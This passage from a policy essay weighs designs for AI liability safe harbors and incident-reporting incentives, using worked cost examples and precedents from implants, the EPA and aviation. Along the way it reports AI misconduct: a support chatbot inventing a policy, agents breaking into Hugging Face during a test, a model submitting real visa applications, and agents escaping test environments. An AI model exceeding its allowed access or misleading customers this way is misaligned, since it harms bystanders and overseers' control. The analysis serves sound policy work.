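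They expect a large supplier that serves many markets to leave one, as DuPont did when it stopped supplying implant makers, if the customers there are small enough to go bankrupt and the risks are hard to predict or write into a contract. They name AI as a likely example. A general-purpose AI developer might refuse to serve medical startups for the same reasons. But medicine could be a much larger share of an AI developer's revenue than implants were of DuPont's, so the developer would have more reason to stay.

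### The law that brought suppliers back

The U.S. *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* lets suppliers of implant materials and parts get most lawsuits dismissed quickly. A supplier remains liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the specifications in its contract. If the supplier and the implant's manufacturer share owners and the manufacturer cannot pay, a court can treat the supplier as the manufacturer. Congress noted that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, and that the cost of defending lawsuits was one reason suppliers had left the market. It also stated that the act's protections "do not protect negligent suppliers".

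Implant patenting recovered over the four or five years after the act. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the act's effect, because implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering stronger indemnity contracts. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level relative to other devices, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

The act is a good precedent for protecting a company that has little safety work to do. DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic, and Vitek decided how to use it in jaw implants. DuPont could not have made the implants safe without becoming an expert in them, but Vitek could have, and it was still liable. The triage developer is more like Vitek, because it designed the product and its own tests had found the flaw.

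A company that supplied a general-purpose model to the triage developer would be closer to DuPont, but it could test its model on medical questions and retrain it. Each improvement could help thousands of deployers at once, so protecting the company from lawsuits could reduce safety more than protecting a plastics supplier did.

The 1998 act is also stricter than the RISE Act in that it keeps a supplier liable for failing to meet its specifications, while the RISE Act might excuse a developer whose model could not do what the developer had honestly claimed.

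## Which designs keep legal certainty without removing the incentive to take care?

The 1998 act that brought implant suppliers back gave them only narrow protection, and a legislature could narrow an AI safe harbor in other ways. It could let victims overturn the protection with evidence, cap damages instead of barring claims, or protect developers only from claims by their customers. It could also end protection when a developer knows about a danger or has an outdated certificate.

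### A presumption that victims can overturn

A firm with a rebuttable presumption still gains from extra precautions, because they make it harder for a victim to prove the firm was careless.

Suppose firms A and B from the earlier example get a presumption if they spend at least $2 million on certified care. The table shows the chance that a court would still hold each firm liable after an accident.

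| Spent on care | A: chance of liability | A: expected cost | B: chance of liability | B: expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2m | 50% | $4.50m | 10% | **$2.50m** |
| $3m | 10% | **$3.35m** | 2% | $3.07m |
| $4m | 0% | $4.00m | 0% | $4.00m |

Firm A spends $3 million, the best amount for society, instead of the $4 million it would spend without protection. Firm B joins because $2.5 million is less than the $2.75 million it would expect to pay outside, and it doubles its spending on care to $2 million. Firm C still stays out because it has too little to lose.

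These results depend on the invented numbers. If a certified firm that spent $2 million lost less than 27% of the time, A would stop at $2 million, as it would under immunity. If a certified firm that spent $3 million lost more than 29% of the time, A would go back to $4 million. B would not join if its chance of losing at $2 million were above 15%. A presumption therefore has to be strong enough to reassure careful firms but weak enough that careless firms can still lose, and nobody will know whether it meets both conditions until courts have decided some cases.

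Legislators can influence the presumption's strength through the standard of proof required to rebut it. In most civil cases, a claimant must show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true. If a statute required "clear and convincing" evidence, a harder test, the presumption would be closer to immunity.

Legislators can also decide who has to produce the evidence. In the triage case, the patient could overturn the presumption only if she obtained the developer's internal tests. A statute could withdraw the presumption from any developer that refused to hand them over. The EU's product liability directive similarly lets courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

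The main drawback of a presumption is that it doesn't stop lawsuits. A developer that wins may still spend years handing over documents and paying lawyers. Mortgage lenders seemed nearly as comfortable with a presumption as with a full safe harbor, but they can check a borrower's income against a few records, and AI developers have no equivalent check.

### A ceiling on damages

If liability is capped, a certified firm knows the most it can lose and is easier to insure. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry pays for a radiation accident to the maximum insurance it can get. Certification by a federal body would be voluntary, and the cap would encourage AI developers to seek it.

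The next table compares caps with the other designs. In each row, a firm qualifies by spending at least $2 million on certified care.

| Protection | A's care | B's care | C's care | Total care plus expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4m | $1m | $0 | $24.8m |
| Immunity | $2m | $2m | $0 | $24.0m |
| Presumption, as above | $3m | $2m | $0 | $23.5m |
| Damages capped at $25m | $2m | $2m | $0 | $24.0m |
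| Damages capped at $50m | $3m | $2m | $0 | $23.5m |
| Damages capped at $80m | $4m | $1m | $0 | $24.8m |

A $50 million cap works as well as the presumption, but only a cap between about $42 million and $55 million gets A to spend $3 million. No cap in the table helps C, which has only $15 million.

Caps on damages work worst for catastrophes. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, preventing $2 billion of expected harm. Taking that precaution would save a developer with $300 billion in assets $300 million in expected damages. If damages were capped at $20 billion, roughly what Trout thought insurers could cover for one company, the developer would save only $20 million.

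Cutting damages by a fixed share partly avoids this problem. Halving them has the same effect on A and B as the $50 million cap, but a firm would still gain from making a large accident smaller, at least as long as it could pay the halved damages.

A milder option is to bar only punitive damages, as Connecticut and Texas do for firms that follow a data security framework. Such a rule would have reduced Tesla's bill in the Florida Autopilot case from about $243 million to $43 million. The victims would still have received Tesla's share of the compensation for their losses, and Tesla would have avoided the part of the award that was hardest to predict.

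With any other cap, someone has to bear the losses above it. Haykel discusses no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The US vaccine injury program works this way. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and manufacturers pay the same rate whatever their safety record. To encourage care as well as pay victims, an AI fund would have to charge riskier developers more.

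### Immunity from customers but not bystanders

Customers can punish an unsafe developer without going to court. Haykel describes how, in April 2025, a support chatbot at Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many customers canceled, and the company's chief executive apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies.

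Bystanders aren't customers, so they can't press a developer to take more care by cancelling a subscription. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking one of OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no chance to ask for better safeguards.

A safe harbor could therefore bar claims by a certified developer's customers and leave everyone else free to sue. If half of the $100 million harm in the example fell on bystanders, the firms would face $50 million in damages, which would have the same effect as the $50 million cap. If only a quarter fell on bystanders, A would cut its spending on care to $2 million, unless its customers were willing to pay more for a safer product.

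In the triage case, the design would stop the hospital, as the customer, from recovering its losses from the developer, but the patient could still sue. The RISE Act would bar the patient's claim too.

The design suits customers who can judge the product, so it needs the kind of disclosure the RISE Act requires. It would work poorly for people who use a free chatbot, especially children, because they cannot test the model or negotiate terms. A legislature would probably have to limit the immunity to claims by business customers. But developers can already limit many business customers' claims by contract, so the immunity would add little certainty.

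### Exceptions for dangers the firm knew about

An exception for recklessness might not help the triage patient. The developer could argue that it was not reckless because the flaw seriously delays only four patients in a million. An exception for known dangers would fit her case better, because the developer's records show that it found the flaw.

However, every frontier developer knows that users can sometimes get around its safeguards, so no developer would be protected if any known weakness ended the protection. The exception could instead apply only when the developer knew about a specific flaw and could have fixed it for less than the harm it was likely to cause. A court would compare the $300,000 fix with the $800,000 in likely harm for one documented flaw, which is much easier than judging the developer's whole safety program. The developer could make the same comparison in advance,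 so it would keep most of its legal certainty.

As with HIPAA's "actual knowledge" condition, a developer can keep its immunity by not looking for flaws. Suppose a $50,000 test has a 20% chance of finding a flaw like the one in the triage model. The test is worth running because it would prevent $160,000 of expected harm at an expected cost of $110,000, including any fix. But a developer that is immune unless it knows about a flaw would save money by skipping the test.

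Adding the words "or should have known" restores some of the incentive. The developer would run the test if it thought a court would blame it for an undiscovered flaw at least 69% of the time. But deciding what a developer should have known is much like deciding an ordinary negligence case, so most of the legal certainty disappears.

A better compromise may be to list the searches a developer must carry out. For example, it might have to compare the model's errors across groups of patients, investigate complaints from hospitals and follow up on published research about similar models. A developer that had done these searches would be liable only for flaws it knew about. It could check in advance whether it had searched enough, but it would still escape liability for a danger that none of the searches could reveal.

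### How long can a certificate stay meaningful?

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months.

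| Age of a technical standard | Growth in the time horizon, if the trend continues |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 16 months | 22 times |
| 24 months | 100 times |

The California agency that will write SB 813's criteria has until January 2028, about 16 months after the governor signed the act. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a new version of a security framework. Such periods may be reasonable for password rules, but they could mean testing an AI agent against a standard written for models that handled tasks at most a tenth as long. The best public models reached 27-hour tasks in November 2026, so another year on this trend would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A checklist for the earlier models might not cover what an agent could do to other people's computers if nobody looked at its work for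 a month.

A standard's expiry date should depend on the kind of system, because a longer time horizon doesn't make every product more dangerous. The risk that a triage model misses a heart attack depends on how well it reads symptoms, and a standard for that might last for years. For frontier agents, a standard that nobody has reviewed for six months is probably already doubtful, and after a year it would be hard to justify more than a weak presumption.

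A certificate for one version of a model goes out of date more slowly than the standard it was issued under, because that version doesn't change. The certificate could stay valid after the standard expires, as long as no new model could qualify under the old rules. But people may find new ways to misuse an unchanged model.

Frequent renewal is expensive. At *Frontier AI Auditing*'s rough prices, a basic audit every three months would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but a startup might give up on the safe harbor.

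Ending protection whenever the model changes can also discourage safety fixes. Suppose the figures for firm A cover one year, and it has immunity with $2 million of care. If an update ended that immunity for three months while a verifier checked the new version, the firm would face about $1.1 million in expected damages. A $300,000 safety fix would then cost it about $1.4 million in total. A statute could avoid this by briefly extending protection after a genuine safety fix, provided the developer promptly asked for a new review.

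Safe harbors should also include a rule for when new standards are late, as the EU's have been. One option is to weaken the protection in steps, from an affirmative defense to a presumption after six months, and then to ordinary evidence after a year. If the protection is permanent, developers that help write standards have a reason to keep the old version. Phasing it out would encourage them to finish the new one.

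### What happened when regulators rewarded self-reporting

Standards can stay current only if the people who write them learn about new failures, and developers often learn of these first. A law can protect developers that report failures, but the evidence on such protections from other industries is mixed.

The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted an audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A firm that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, avoids the punitive part of the fine. If it finds the violation some other way, the agency reduces that part by 75%. The agency can still collect whatever the firm gained by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations, those that caused serious harm and those the government would have found anyway.

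Firms have mostly used the policy to disclose small problems. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations firms disclosed with those the EPA found on its own in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and more often concerned reporting than pollution. Firms weren't necessarily hiding serious violations, because the policy excludes the most harmful ones and inspectors tend to pursue large cases. But the comparison gives little reason to think that lower fines lead firms to disclose their most dangerous problems.

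Two later studies by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel are more encouraging. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Leniency seems to work best when firms also have reason to expect enforcement.

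An airline crash in December 1974 led to a reporting system for aviation. A TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots and others report mistakes confidentially. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually waives any fine or license suspension. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. The system has received more than two million reports.

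The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots have little reason to hide these collisions, so the estimate provides little evidence about the effect of legal protection on reporting.

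Protecting companies that report their own violations can let them continue those violations if nobody checks that they have fixed the problem. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used an FAA voluntary disclosure program to report that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. It then kept flying some of them for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

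Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems succeed both in teaching safety lessons and in holding companies responsible, because fines discourage voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. On this view, an AI regulator that can fine developers should not also receive their voluntary reports.

### The federal offer to companies that report

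AI companies reported some incidents in 2026 without any promise of protection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

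According to The Next Web's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026), companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. The EPA's policy would give little credit for such late disclosures.

State law may not have required a report even for the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require kinds of actual harm that the attack did not cause. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which is hard to establish before an investigation. Arnold and Llerena also warn that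 companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet.

The administration's AI task force demanded incident reports in October and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At a meeting on November 12, it turned to incentives, but accounts of the meeting differ. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relies on Reuters, describes only a discussion of possible approaches, with no new legal protection.

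A December 7 memo to agencies went further by covering security incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. According to the Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), agencies have 12 months to prepare these measures, which would mean companies have no new protection yet.

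The requirement to fix weaknesses is a good feature, and the Southwest case suggests that agencies should check that companies comply. But news accounts of the memo mention no reporting deadline and no exclusion for incidents that outsiders have already found. Without such limits, a company could wait until a researcher was about to publish and then claim the protection.

A memo can change how federal agencies use their powers, but it cannot by itself stop an injured person from suing under state law. That is good for victims but limits how much the memo can encourage reporting. Suppose an AI agent does $5 million of damage to another company's systems, and the victim has a 20% chance of tracing the damage to the developer if the developer says nothing. Silence costs the developer $1 million in expected damages. A report that reveals who was responsible costs it $5 million, even if the regulator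 charges no fine. The developer would do better to report only if the fine for being caught after staying silent were at least $20 million, so leniency has to come with a large penalty for silence.

### The 2015 cyber information-sharing law

The memo is meant to extend the protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act shields companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats in the required way, but not for the damage an attack does.

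Reports conflict on whether the act is still in force. Stan's article on the memo says the act's protections lapsed in January, while 정 says Congress extended them to December 11. The conflict seems to arise because the act lapsed twice, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports, and Congress then revived it. EconoTimes identifies the latest extension as Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2, 2026, which set the December 11 expiry date. The act was therefore in force when the administration issued the memo, four days before that date.

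Business groups want the annual defense bill to renew the cyber information-sharing law for ten years, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. A company deciding whether to share information in December 2026 could not know whether the same protection would exist in January. Expiry dates are useful for technical standards, but legal protection for reporting needs to last, and companies need to know that a lapse will not affect reports they have already made.

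### A bill that protects the report but not the conduct

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about events such as a model evading human control, an attempt to steal a model, or signs that a model could help people build weapons. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented harm, the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never received.

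In return, nobody could use the report against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with a risk to security or public safety. The developer would still be liable for the incident if a claimant could prove the case with other evidence. Describing its original test logs in a report would not make them secret, since the bill protects only material created solely for reporting.

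This design comes closer than the memo to separating learning from blame. It also supplies the penalty for failing to report, which could be up to $2 million a day. In the example above, the penalty could reach $20 million in ten days. Developers would also have less to fear from reporting because their reports would be exempt from public records laws.

Because of that confidentiality, a company whose systems an agent had damaged might never learn which developer was responsible, and the bill doesn't require the government to tell it. A duty to notify identifiable victims would solve this, but it would make reporting more expensive for developers.

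The bill could also discourage testing, because a developer has to report only what it knows or reasonably believes. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by looking less carefully for risks. They also suggest letting companies combine or anonymize some reports. Even with those changes, the bill would probably not have helped the woman in the triage case, because it covers threats to national security and public safety, and a model that underrates some heart attacks does not clearly fit any category on its list.
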